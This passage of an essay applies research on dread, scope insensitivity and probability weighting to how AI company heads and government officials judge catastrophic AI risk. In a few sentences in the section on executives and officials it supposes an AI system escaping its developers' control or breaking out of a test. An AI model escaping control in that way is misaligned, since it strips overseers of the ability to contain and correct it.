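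Attacks in Europe suggest that the result of avoiding a feared form of travel depends on what alternatives people have. After bombers attacked commuter trains in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they did not drive more and road deaths did not rise. After the London bombings of July 2005, Ayton and colleagues found 7.1% fewer underground journeys than expected and 10.6% more bicycle journeys. Cyclists suffered 214 (15.4%) more casualties than expected in the second half of that year, while car casualties did not increase.

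Gigerenzer doubts that control is enough to explain why people fear flying more than driving. A driver has control that an airline passenger lacks, but the person sitting next to the driver has hardly any and usually isn't afraid either. Another explanation he mentions is that people don't know the odds. By one estimate, driving 12 miles is about as dangerous as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles.

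### Germany after Fukushima

A government that acts on dread can make this kind of exchange for a whole country. In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Angela Merkel's government had extended the working lives of Germany's reactors months earlier. Within days of the accident it ordered the oldest ones shut down, and that summer parliament voted to close all the reactors by 2022.

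In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power plant records to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They estimated that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost at around $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from these deaths. Even the highest estimates of what Germany saved in accident risk and nuclear waste were far below that total.

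German officials could learn little about the condition of their own reactors from an accident on the other side of the world, but it may have changed how well they thought anyone understood the technology. Slovic and colleagues call this an accident's signal potential. They asked 21 women to rate ten imaginary accidents that differed in the number of deaths and in how much they revealed about a hazard. The women's ratings of grief and suffering depended mostly on how many people died. Their ratings of how much they would worry, and how much effort should go into preventing another accident, depended on what the accident revealed and had no relation to the number of deaths. In a second study, 78 students rated accidents that each killed one or two people. Accidents involving hazards that scored high on both dread and unknown had the strongest signal, and signal potential had a correlation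 of 0.94 with how serious the students thought the accident was. Both samples are small, but the results fit the reaction to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody immediately but led to stricter rules and higher costs for the whole industry.

German officials may not have felt any dread themselves. Many German voters had opposed nuclear power for decades, an earlier government had already passed a phase-out law, and Merkel's party faced an important state election two weeks after the accident. An official who fears only for their job may behave like one who fears radiation. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain how events that experts consider minor can have large effects on society, using social and cultural processes as well as individual psychology. The 1,100 deaths also depended on a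 separate decision to keep burning coal. Still, the German case shows that a government with good scientific advice can act quickly against a dreaded hazard and accept a less frightening one that kills more people.

### Where AI belongs

Catastrophic AI risk has nearly every feature that put nuclear reactors in the high-dread, unknown corner of the table. The public did not choose the risk and cannot control it. It is new, it could kill everyone at once, and experts disagree about how that would happen. But most people know AI as something they choose to use for ordinary tasks, more like a home appliance. Radiation was split in a similar way, with nuclear reactors at one extreme of the table and X-ray machines far from them. How much people dread AI probably depends on whether they have in mind a system that could cause a catastrophe or an ordinary tool.

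Recent surveys provide only indirect evidence, because they did not ask about dread or about how well people thought science understood the risk. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 Germans and 119 academic AI experts about things that AI might do within ten years. Participants rated how likely each one was, how risky it was for them personally and how useful it would be, on scales converted to run from −100 to +100. The scores are not probabilities. Across all 71 scenarios, the average risk score was 35 for the public and 19 for the experts. The average usefulness score was −5 for the public and 15 for the experts.

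| Scenario | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Personal risk: experts | Personal risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| AI supervises our private life | 61 | 56 | 65 | 67 |

Both the public and the experts gave the supervision of private life a higher personal risk score than the destruction of humanity. They may reasonably have let likelihood affect their answers about risk, since supervision seemed much more likely to them. Either way, if dread of mass death dominated the public's view of AI, the public should have rated extinction as the most threatening scenario, and it did not. The individual expert scores are imprecise because each participant saw only 15 of the scenarios, so only about 25 experts rated each one.

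*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an American survey of 400 registered voters and 120 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. They rated how likely and how damaging each of 18 AI risks would be. Both groups considered existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, less likely than economic or ethical harms but more damaging. Voters gave higher ratings than experts for both likelihood and damage across the 18 risks, and a larger share of them wanted AI development to slow down. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the experts are complacent or the voters alarmist. The experts who answered may also not be typical, since 8,000 researchers were emailed and only 120 took part.

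### Calm executives and alarmed officials

Running an AI company should keep a person's dread of the technology low. The head of the company chose the risk, works with AI every day, and can order a test or delay a release. People also often overestimate what such control achieves. In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr compared risks and benefits across industries and concluded that the public accepts risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones with the same benefit. Later work by Slovic, his colleagues and others found that familiarity, control and other characteristics also matter. The executive has choice, familiarity and control, and most of the public has none of them, although both would die in the same catastrophe.

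Expecting large benefits should lower dread further. People tend to think a technology is less risky the more useful they believe it is, though a technology can be both useful and dangerous. Brauner and colleagues found this pattern among both experts and the public, but it was much weaker among the experts (a correlation between risk and benefit of −0.30, compared with −0.64). But benefits counted about three times as much as risks in the experts' overall opinion of AI, and only about twice as much in the public's. These experts were academics who don't run AI companies, so the comparison with executives is loose. A more direct test would be to ask executives about their own company's systems and a rival's. If control and benefit keep their dread low, they should be more afraid of the rival's AI, even when the two systems are equally capable.

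Executives could also be calm because they judge hazards the way the experts in *Rating the Risks* did, by how many people each one kills in a year. Human extinction has caused no deaths so far, so it would rate as a low risk by that measure.

Officials have less control over AI than executives do and less to gain from it, but until something happens, the danger is one of many abstract problems they face. Slovic and colleagues describe how people judge an event as likely when they can easily remember or imagine an example. Sales of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then decline as memories fade, and people who live on flood plains tend to prepare only for a flood as bad as the last one. Officials who think this way would do little about AI for years and then react strongly to one vivid event, such as an attack in which AI helped or a system that escaped its developers' control.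 Their reaction would depend more on what the event seemed to reveal about AI than on how many people it killed. The public alarm about AI in September 2026 offers a chance to test these predictions.

Such a reaction might also be too narrow. After somebody poisoned Tylenol capsules in 1982, Americans became afraid of other over-the-counter medicines, but not of foods that could have been poisoned just as easily. An official who has just dealt with an AI-assisted biological attack might similarly tighten the rules on biology and do nothing about the risk of losing control of AI. And as in Germany, the official might not look closely at what replaces the thing they ban.

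Executives and officials could also draw opposite lessons from the same event. After Three Mile Island, some people were sure that a catastrophic meltdown could happen, while others grew more confident because the safety systems had contained the damage. If an AI system broke out of a test and its developers caught it within hours, a minister might see this as a warning of something much worse, while the company's head might see it as proof that the safeguards work.

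## Scope insensitivity: one death, a million deaths and everyone's death

Scope insensitivity is the failure to weigh disasters by how many people they would kill. Even if fear stops rising after the first hundred deaths, people can still reason about numbers. A minister who is equally afraid of two disasters could spend a thousand times more on preventing the one that would kill a thousand times as many people.

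Some sensible attitudes resemble scope insensitivity. A second steak is worth less than the first to somebody who has just eaten, but the millionth victim of a disaster loses as much as the first. A limited budget also limits what people offer, since somebody who would pay $80 to save some lives but has only $500 to spare can't pay $8,000 to save a hundred times as many. That explains low offers for big programmes, but not a preference between two programmes that cost the same. Other people take the person-affecting view, on which extinction is as bad as eight billion deaths and no worse. They should still be willing to do 8,000 times more to prevent extinction than to prevent a million deaths.

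### Two thousand birds or 200,000

After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in March 1989, Exxon expected a claim for damages based on contingent valuation, a method in which researchers ask people what they would pay for something that nobody sells, such as the survival of seabirds. The company hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute to examine the method. In one of their experiments, reported in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues recruited people in two shopping malls and asked what they would pay to prevent the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 waterfowl. Each person saw only one of the three numbers. The average offers, as Yudkowsky's chapter gives them, were $80, $78 and $88, so the average was only a tenth higher for a hundred times as many birds.

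This suited Exxon, because a method that puts nearly the same price on 2,000 birds and 200,000 is a poor way to set damages. Kevin Boyle, one of the economists, says in a foreword to the study by Desvousges and colleagues that Exxon put no pressure on them, though they kept the questions simple because a judge or jury might hear the answers.

Critics of the experiment think its result mostly reflects a weak survey. Carson, Flores and Meade (2001), in *Contingent Valuation*, argue that careful design solves many of the method's alleged problems, and that the literature as a whole doesn't support the claim that the method's results contradict economic theory. (Meade worked for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a government agency that assesses damage from oil spills, so both sides had an interest in the outcome.) In their view, respondents need to understand what they would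 get, who would provide it, and why they might really have to pay. Interviewers usually spend 20 to 40 minutes explaining this. Respondents also value a particular plan rather than birds in general, so anyone who doubts that a plan could save 200,000 birds has a reason not to offer more for it.

Carson and colleagues also discuss the suspicion that people name a sum only to look good. In one test, which used a survey about the Exxon Valdez spill, half the respondents put their answers in a locked ballot box so that the interviewer couldn't see them, and they offered about as much as the others. That rules out showing off to the interviewer, but people may still pay for the private satisfaction of having helped, which needn't grow with the number of birds.

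The two sides are partly arguing about different things. People pass the economists' test if they offer more for a larger benefit, even if the increase isn't proportional. Yudkowsky cites a survey by Carson himself and Robert Mitchell on the risk from chlorinated drinking water. When the stated risk rose about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, the average offer rose about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. That sensitivity to scope might satisfy a court, but somebody whose concern grows only fourfold when the danger grows 600-fold would still badly underrate extinction. Good surveys seem to eliminate complete insensitivity but leave much of the partial kind.

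### The same lives in a larger camp

*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) tested how people value human lives rather than birds, without asking for offers of money, which are limited by people's budgets. The researchers asked 54 students to imagine being officials of a small country choosing between programmes. Two of the programmes cost the same and would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of these with a jobs programme and a roads programme at home, on a scale from −6 to +6. On average, they slightly preferred helping the small camp to the programmes at home (0.45), but slightly preferred the programmes at home to helping the large camp (−0.20). When asked directly, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 42% had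 no preference and 14% chose the larger camp.

The effect was bigger in a second study, in which 162 students considered sending a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. The plane would meet another 45% of the need for clean water in a small camp, but only another 2% in a large one. Excluding those who wrongly thought the plane would save more lives in a small camp, the students chose to send it to small camps 93% of the time and to large camps 59% of the time. A large camp size reduced their willingness to send the plane just as much when the camp already had 93% of the water it needed, which suggests that they weren't avoiding large camps for practical reasons such as riots over scarce water or the risk that people would catch cholera again.

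In a third study, 165 students imagined running a charity and stated how many lives a $10 million treatment would have to save to deserve the money. About 65% of them required more lives saved for diseases that kill more people. Their median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that kills 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 lives for one that kills 290,000. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, and their median was 100. When the students then saw three treatments together, with the number of lives each would save, most ranked the treatment that saved the most lives highest.

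These students judged a rescue by the share of the problem it solved. A board that did the same could undervalue safety work on AI. A measure that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 saves 80,000 lives on average, more than many public health programmes do, but the board would see it as removing only 0.001% of the problem.

### Pandas as pictures and as dots

Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, trace scope insensitivity to how people arrive at a value. People who go by feeling react to whether something is present but hardly to how much of it there is, while people who calculate respond more steadily to the amount. In one of their experiments, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Enough Is Enough*, participants said how much they would donate to save either one panda or four. Some saw a picture of each panda, and others saw a dot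 for each. Those who saw dots offered significantly more for four pandas than for one, but those who saw pictures did not.

In another experiment, participants offered money for five or ten Madonna CDs after either reporting their feelings about emotional topics or solving numerical problems. Schley, de Langhe and Long (2020), in *System 1 Is Not Scope Insensitive*, report that the number of CDs affected offers less among those asked about their feelings, and list several later studies with similar results.

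The effect seems to be real but small. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to replicate *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, by Feldman and Tam in 2021, and classes the outcome as mixed. They repeated an experiment that compared music books with cash and found that the kind of reward changed people's sensitivity to the amount in the predicted direction. This effect explained about 1% of the variation in answers, compared with 2% in the original.

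Schley and colleagues also dispute the explanation. In most of the earlier studies each person saw a single amount, so researchers had to guess the shape of the curve from two group averages. When people see three or more options together, their quick judgments seem to follow the options' rank. A tablet computer with 128 gigabytes of storage feels about halfway between one with 64 and one with 256, although the second gap is twice as large as the first. These experiments used consumer goods and charities, so they can't establish whether the same holds for deaths. If it does, a list of "serious", "catastrophic" and "existential" risks would make extinction feel one step worse than a catastrophe, and an official who reads such lists could miss a several-thousandfold difference between neighbouring entries.

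### The felt weight of eight billion deaths

Psychologists often describe this flattening with a power function, in which n deaths have a felt weight of n to the power b. The weight grows in proportion to the deaths if b is 1, and any number of deaths weighs as much as one if b is 0. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite an experiment on the death tolls of wars in which b was 0.32. They add that a war with nine times the deaths therefore seemed about three times as large, but an exponent of 0.32 gives only about twice. The drinking-water survey implies a b of about 0.22, since 600 to the power 0.22 is roughly 4.

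| Number of deaths | Felt weight at b = 1 | At b = 0.32 | At b = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9 | 5 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 83 | 21 |
| 8 billion | 8 billion | 1,480 | 150 |

To someone with an exponent of 0.32, everyone's death feels 18 times as bad as a million deaths, although it involves 8,000 times as many deaths. This person isn't callous, since a single stranger's death has the same weight in every column.

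Scope insensitivity does not reduce the weight people give their own death, because it is only one death. Suppose someone values their own life at $10 million, like the average American in the earlier examples, but would pay only five cents to cut a stranger's risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, which values one stranger's life at $5,000. If they value lives in proportion to their number, the lives of all eight billion people are worth $40 trillion to them, four million times as much as their own. At b = 0.32, they value everyone else's survival at 1,480 × $5,000, or $7.4 million, which is less than their own life. At b = 0.22, they value it at about $750,000.

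The result depends on the five cents, which is an invented figure. Somebody who would pay a dollar for the stranger's safety values everyone else's survival at $148 million when b is 0.32, which is still nearly 15 times the value of their own life. Applying the war experiment to the end of humanity is also a large extrapolation, and its participants judged how large a death toll seemed, not what they would give up to prevent it. When participants read the same death tolls as deaths per day, b rose to 0.99, so their judgments grew almost in proportion to the number of deaths. Since a change of units can triple the exponent, it can't be a fixed feature of how a person values lives.

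### Parfit's three outcomes

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only extinction ends human history.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked a version of this question in studies with about 2,500 participants, who were members of the British and American public and Oxford students. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the share killed from 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, as expected, then said which gap was greater.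 Other groups answered the same questions about zebras or about a catastrophe that makes people sterile, or answered them after reading an extra passage about the future.

| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras, not people | 44% | 35% |
| It leaves people sterile and kills nobody | 47% | 29% |
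| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Most people answered as Parfit predicted. All the differences from the first row are statistically significant except the American result for sterility. Among the Oxford students, 37% found extinction uniquely bad without extra information, and 77% did when told that humanity's future would otherwise be wonderful. Schubert and colleagues also recruited people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 who ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without extra information.

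The 23% does not measure scope insensitivity, because someone who counts deaths accurately and someone whose concern barely rises with the number of deaths could give the same answer. Killing 80% of humanity means 6.4 billion deaths, and killing the rest adds 1.6 billion. Anyone who counts deaths accurately and gives no weight to future people should therefore say that the first gap is larger, by a factor of four. At b = 0.32 the first gap is larger still, because a catastrophe that kills 80% already has 93% of the felt weight of extinction.

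The prompts show that many people hadn't thought about the future until somebody mentioned it. The reminder more than doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad in both countries. It also more or less supplied Parfit's argument, so some participants may have been going along with the text. The passage about a wonderful future, by contrast, changes the facts. People who expect the future to be no better than today (the average expectation in an American survey by the same researchers was only slightly better) can answer that question differently from the plain one without being inconsistent. The head of an AI company who expects superintelligence to cure diseases and end poverty has already accepted something like the wonderful future, and on this evidence should be more likely than the public to find extinction uniquely bad.

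### Sixth out of eight

Most people think human extinction would be bad. In an American survey by Schubert and colleagues, 78% said so, as did between 66% and 70% in three surveys in the United States and China reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026). Most other respondents said it would be neither good nor bad. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, from the same group, found that people preferred a small humanity that lasts a very long time to a larger one that ends sooner, so many seem to care about the survival of the species for its own sake.

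How much Americans care about preventing extinction depends on how one asks. Of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the highest priority of governments and society. The median participant wanted 11% of the world's income spent on it, which is within the optimal range in Jones's model. But when 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes.

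They ranked extinction low even though they thought it was possible. The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. For preventing extinction to become the top priority, they said the chance would have to be 30% and 40% respectively, again at the median. To make the stakes more vivid, Coleman and colleagues then had half of 1,000 participants first say how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. Answering this question first lowered their median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%.

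Even a threshold of 9.5% is hard to reconcile with counting lives. Suppose someone would make the city the top priority only if its destruction were certain. If they weighed deaths in proportion, they should give the whole world the same priority at a 1 in 8,000 chance of destruction, or about 0.01%. People can have other reasons to set a high threshold, such as doubting that governments can do much. Most participants thought society could reduce the risk, but the researchers didn't ask by how much.

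The lower threshold had no detectable effect on how participants divided resources between extinction and other problems. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value didn't change participants' priorities either. The trained group's median estimate of the probability of extinction this century was 5%, against 12% in the untrained group. People apparently don't set their priorities by multiplying a probability by a death toll, so correcting one of those numbers has little effect on their priorities.

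### A private gain larger than either

Suppose the person with the five-cent concern for strangers runs an AI company, and going ahead would earn them $10 billion but carry a 10% chance of disaster. If they count deaths in proportion, a 10% chance of a million deaths is as bad to them as losing $500 million, and a 10% chance of everyone's death is as bad as losing $4 trillion. They would accept the first risk and refuse the second. At b = 0.32, those figures fall to about $42,000 and $740,000. Everyone's death includes their own, but even if they value their own life at a thousand times the average, a 10% chance of losing it raises the second figure only to about $1 billion, so they would accept both risks.

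Scope insensitivity supports the prediction that "very bad" and "everyone dies" will feel much the same to a person who decides about AI, so a private gain large enough to outweigh the first can also outweigh the second. The dollar figures exaggerate the appeal of that gain, because in Jones's model another billion adds very little to the life of someone already rich. But the gain needn't be money, and even a modest one could be worth more than $740,000.

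The example also shows that such a person may treat the two disasters differently only out of concern for their own life, since extinction is far more likely to kill them.

That suggests a way to tell insensitivity from selfishness. Researchers could ask a company head how much they would pay to remove a 1% chance of a million deaths, and how much to remove a 1% chance of extinction. Someone who counts every life equally should pay 8,000 times more to remove the risk of extinction. A perfectly selfish person should too, because their own risk of death is 8,000 times higher, though they would pay far less in both cases. Someone whose concern for strangers grows with the number of deaths raised to the power b = 0.32 would pay only about 18 times more for the strangers' sake. The studies cited here tested students and the general public, but Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell found that American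 policymakers also respond weakly to the scale of a programme's impact.

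## Probability weighting: when a small chance counts too much and when it counts as zero

A chief executive who valued all eight billion lives in full could still underrate an AI catastrophe by giving too little weight to its probability. In an expected value, a 10% chance of a disaster counts a tenth as much as a certain one. But people who choose between gambles behave as if the probability were some other number, which psychologists call a decision weight. Whether that weight is too high or too low depends a good deal on how people learned the odds.

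### A curve for stated odds

*Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) provides the best-known estimate. Tversky and Kahneman asked 25 graduate students to choose between sure amounts of money and gambles with stated odds, then worked out which sure loss each student found as bad as each gamble. The students received a flat fee, so no losses were real. For the median student, a 1% chance of losing $400 was as bad as losing $14 for certain, although the expected loss is $4. A 50% chance of losing $200 was only as bad as losing $89 for certain, although the expected loss is $100.

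Tversky and Kahneman summarise such choices with the formula

w(p) = p^g ÷ (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

where p is the stated probability, w(p) is the decision weight, and g controls how far the two differ. If g is 1, they are equal. The median student had a g of 0.69 for losses. For a 10% chance of a loss, p^g is then 0.204 and (1 − p)^g is 0.930. These add up to 1.134, which becomes 1.200 when raised to the power 1/0.69, and 0.204 ÷ 1.200 gives a weight of 17%.

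| Stated chance of a loss | Decision weight | Weight ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 8.4 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 11.1% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 17.0% | 1.7 |
| 25% | 29.4% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 45.4% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 77.5% | 0.9 |

People overweight chances below about 38% and underweight those above it. The top two rows of the table are the least reliable, because the formula fits well only between 5% and 95%. Tversky and Kahneman warn that very small probabilities may be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether", depending on the case. They also expect people to be extra cautious about unlikely losses only when the outcomes are not extreme. The largest loss in their experiment was $400, so applying the curve to anyone's death is an extrapolation.

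A selfish person who nevertheless used these weights in place of the probabilities in Jones's formula would accept less risk. With gamma at 2, the highest risk they would accept for 10% growth falls from 4.9% to about 1.4%. If AI also halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk falls from 29% to just under 25%.

Probability weighting has a less obvious effect on how much people value reducing a danger, which is what most safety decisions are about. Cutting a risk from 1% to zero lowers its decision weight by 4 percentage points, while cutting it from 25% to 20% lowers the weight by only 3.7. A one-point cut changes the weight by almost exactly one point when the risk is around 10%, but by only about 0.7 when it is 25%. A company head who puts the risk at 25% could therefore give the danger slightly too much weight and still undervalue a measure that would reduce it.

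### Odds learned by clicking

Outside the laboratory, people seldom read the odds before they choose. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared choices based on stated odds with choices based on experience, using 100 students in Israel. Half read a description of each gamble. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each as often as they liked to learn what it did before making a single choice for real money.

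In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled outcomes instead.

The samplers had seen too little, with a median of 15 clicks per problem, or about seven per button. Seven clicks leave a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome with a 10% probability. Twelve of the 25 samplers who faced this problem saw the big loss less often than its true odds implied, and all twelve took the gamble, compared with only six of the other 13. Recent clicks also mattered more than early ones. Across all the problems, the outcomes in the second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of final choices, against 59% for the first half, so a rare loss seen early could have much less influence.

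Later experiments mostly confirm the difference. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. Choices based on experience differed from choices based on description by an average of 9.7 percentage points, in the direction expected if people underweight rare events when they learn about them from experience. In 36% of the trials where people decided how long to sample, at least one possible outcome never came up.

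Researchers disagree about whether biased sampling fully explains the description-experience gap. Wulff and colleagues still found a gap in five of six problems when they looked only at people whose samples roughly matched the true odds. But Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, in *The reversed description-experience gap*, found that the gap reversed once they controlled for sampling biases. So it is unclear whether people underweight rare events that they have seen as often as the true odds predict. This matters little for human extinction, because nobody has seen it happen.

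The gap also depends on whether one option is safe. Wulff and colleagues found a difference of about 20 points when one was, but almost none on the same measure when both were risky. A comforting record should therefore have less effect on a company head who expects a rival to launch anyway, and so sees both options as risky, than on a minister who thinks of a pause in AI development as safe.

### Years without a disaster

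Nearly 800,000 people live in the most dangerous zone around Mount Vesuvius, despite warnings from volcanologists and offers of money to leave. In *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, Hertwig and Wulff (2021) suggest that residents stay partly because of their experience, since the volcano last erupted in 1944. They illustrate this with Laplace's rule of succession. After n days without an eruption, the chance that the next day will also pass without one is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). By this rule, someone who has lived there for 20 years can be at least 99.9% sure that tomorrow will be quiet.

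The same rule is much less reassuring over longer periods. After 20 quiet years, it gives about a one in three chance of an eruption in the next ten years. After four years without an AI catastrophe, it would give a one in six chance of one in the next year. That isn't a sensible forecast, because the rule starts by treating every possible rate of disaster as equally likely, but it shows that four safe years are only weak evidence that the risk is low.

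A clean record is even weaker evidence about extinction than about volcanoes. Anyone who can look at the record has survived, so it would be clean whatever the odds had been. AI models also become more capable with each generation, so earlier releases are a limited guide to the risk of a new one. Even if every release carried the same 1% risk, a company would have about a 90% chance of a clean record after ten releases, and the chance of a catastrophe would not reach 50% until the 69th.

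Doctors are in a similar position with rare side effects. Hertwig and Wulff calculate that if 2 in 10,000 children had a seizure after a measles, mumps and rubella vaccination, a doctor would have to give 3,466 doses to have an even chance of seeing a case. Doctors can consult statistics about other doctors' patients, but there are no comparable statistics on how often other civilisations survived advanced AI.

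People can also learn about a risk from warnings, but Hertwig and Wulff report that experience often outweighs a description when people have both, and that a warning has more influence at the start of a decision process than after a run of safe experiences. Many officials will have used chatbots for years before anyone briefs them about extinction, so the briefing is likely to influence them less than it would have at the start.

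A serious AI accident could lead executives and officials to give the risk more weight again, at least for a while. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study in which young drivers drove more carefully after a severe collision, but their risky driving began to rebound in the third month.

It is still uncertain whether the results of button-pressing experiments apply to extinction. Hertwig and Wulff say that research on the description-experience gap doesn't address situations in which people have neither experience of a danger nor a valid description of its odds. AI extinction is arguably one of these, since the stated odds are personal guesses. It is reasonable to expect people to give the risk a weight closer to zero as years pass without disaster, but the experiments don't establish that they will.

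### Paying nothing or paying far too much

People can also ignore a small risk when they know its exact odds. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, let people bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at odds ranging from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where the expected loss was 4 cents but some people bid nothing and others bid far more. When the researchers raised the loss to $40, bids split the same way and stayed split through 50 rounds.

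An average weight can therefore match almost no one's actual weight. If six people in ten treated a 1% risk as zero and the other four treated it as 10%, the average would be 4%, as in the table. A survey that reported only AI executives' average concern could hide the same split, and would then be a poor guide to what any one of them will do.

The same division appears with large sums. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports an experiment with very small odds of a large loss, in which many people would pay nothing for insurance and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the odds were ambiguous, fewer people would pay nothing and the rest offered more. The odds of an AI catastrophe are highly ambiguous, which is a reason to expect fewer people to dismiss it than would dismiss a risk of similar size with known odds.

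In the laboratory studies reported in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One explanation the paper considers is that people refuse to protect themselves when the probability of a loss falls below some threshold, which could explain why some offer nothing for protection.

Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) argue in *Neglecting Disaster* that people may ignore a small risk without being biased. Finding out the true odds of a rare event takes time or money, and someone who expects the risk to be negligible may reasonably not bother. For humanity as a whole, studying AI risk costs very little compared with what is at stake. But an individual official has to make much of the effort to understand it and receives a tiny share of the benefit, so a selfish official could have good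 reason to remain ignorant.

### When the size of the chance drops out

Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argues that people tend to disregard how unlikely a risk is when it arouses strong emotions, so a small chance can count too much. He cites experiments with electric shocks and arsenic, and public reactions to anthrax, abandoned waste dumps and the pesticide Alar.

Probability neglect differs from overweighting in how people respond when the odds change. If a risk rises from 1% to 10%, avoiding it should be worth ten times as much, but on the curve for losses the decision weight rises only about fourfold. Someone who neglected probability entirely would pay the same to avoid either risk. They would get no comfort from a safeguard that cut the risk from 10% to 1%, and might support only measures said to eliminate the risk.

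The evidence for complete neglect of probability is weak. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* argues only that the weighting curve bends more when an outcome arouses feeling. Even this is in doubt, because FORRT's entry on the paper lists one replication, a large international project in 2018, which found a very small effect in the opposite direction. In *A shocking experiment*, Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007) had people choose between gambles with real electric shocks and estimated a weighting curve similar to those from earlier studies, so the participants evidently paid attention to the odds. Choices about money may still be a poor guide to choices about bodily harm, since *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice* notes that decisions about medical side effects can differ markedly from decisions about monetary losses.

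If probability neglect affects decisions about AI, it should mostly affect frightened people, and make them do too much about the risk rather than too little. It is a poor explanation of a calm executive's decisions. Sunstein's argument is about fear, but hope might conceivably have the same effect. Someone desperate for a cure for ageing might then hardly care whether AI had a 10% or a 90% chance of providing it.

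### Surviving several risks at once

People who pay attention to every probability can still combine them badly. If several independent dangers could each end humanity, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each one. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give an example in which humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% gives a higher overall chance of survival (9% × 40%, or 3.6%) than raising the 40% to 80% (4% × 80%, or 3.2%), even though raising the 40% looks much better.

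Elga and colleagues then derive the best way to divide a fixed budget, assuming that each dollar spent on a given risk adds the same amount to the chance of surviving it. For each risk, let s be the current chance of surviving it and a the amount that the entire budget would add to that chance. Money should go first to the risk with the lowest s ÷ a. Spending raises that ratio, and once it equals the next lowest, further money should be split between the two risks so that their ratios stay equal.

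Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving one risk and a 70% chance of surviving another, and the whole budget would add 20 points to either. The ratios are 2.5 and 3.5, so all the money should go to the first risk:

- everything on the first risk: 70% × 70% = 49%
- an even split: 60% × 80% = 48%
- everything on the second risk: 50% × 90% = 45%

Elga and colleagues asked 2,072 Americans to imagine running an organisation with $100 million to divide among three risks. Participants spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured evenness with entropy, which is 0 if one risk gets all the money and about 1.10 if each gets a third. In the first experiment, participants' allocations had an average entropy of 1.03, compared with 0.83 for the best allocations.

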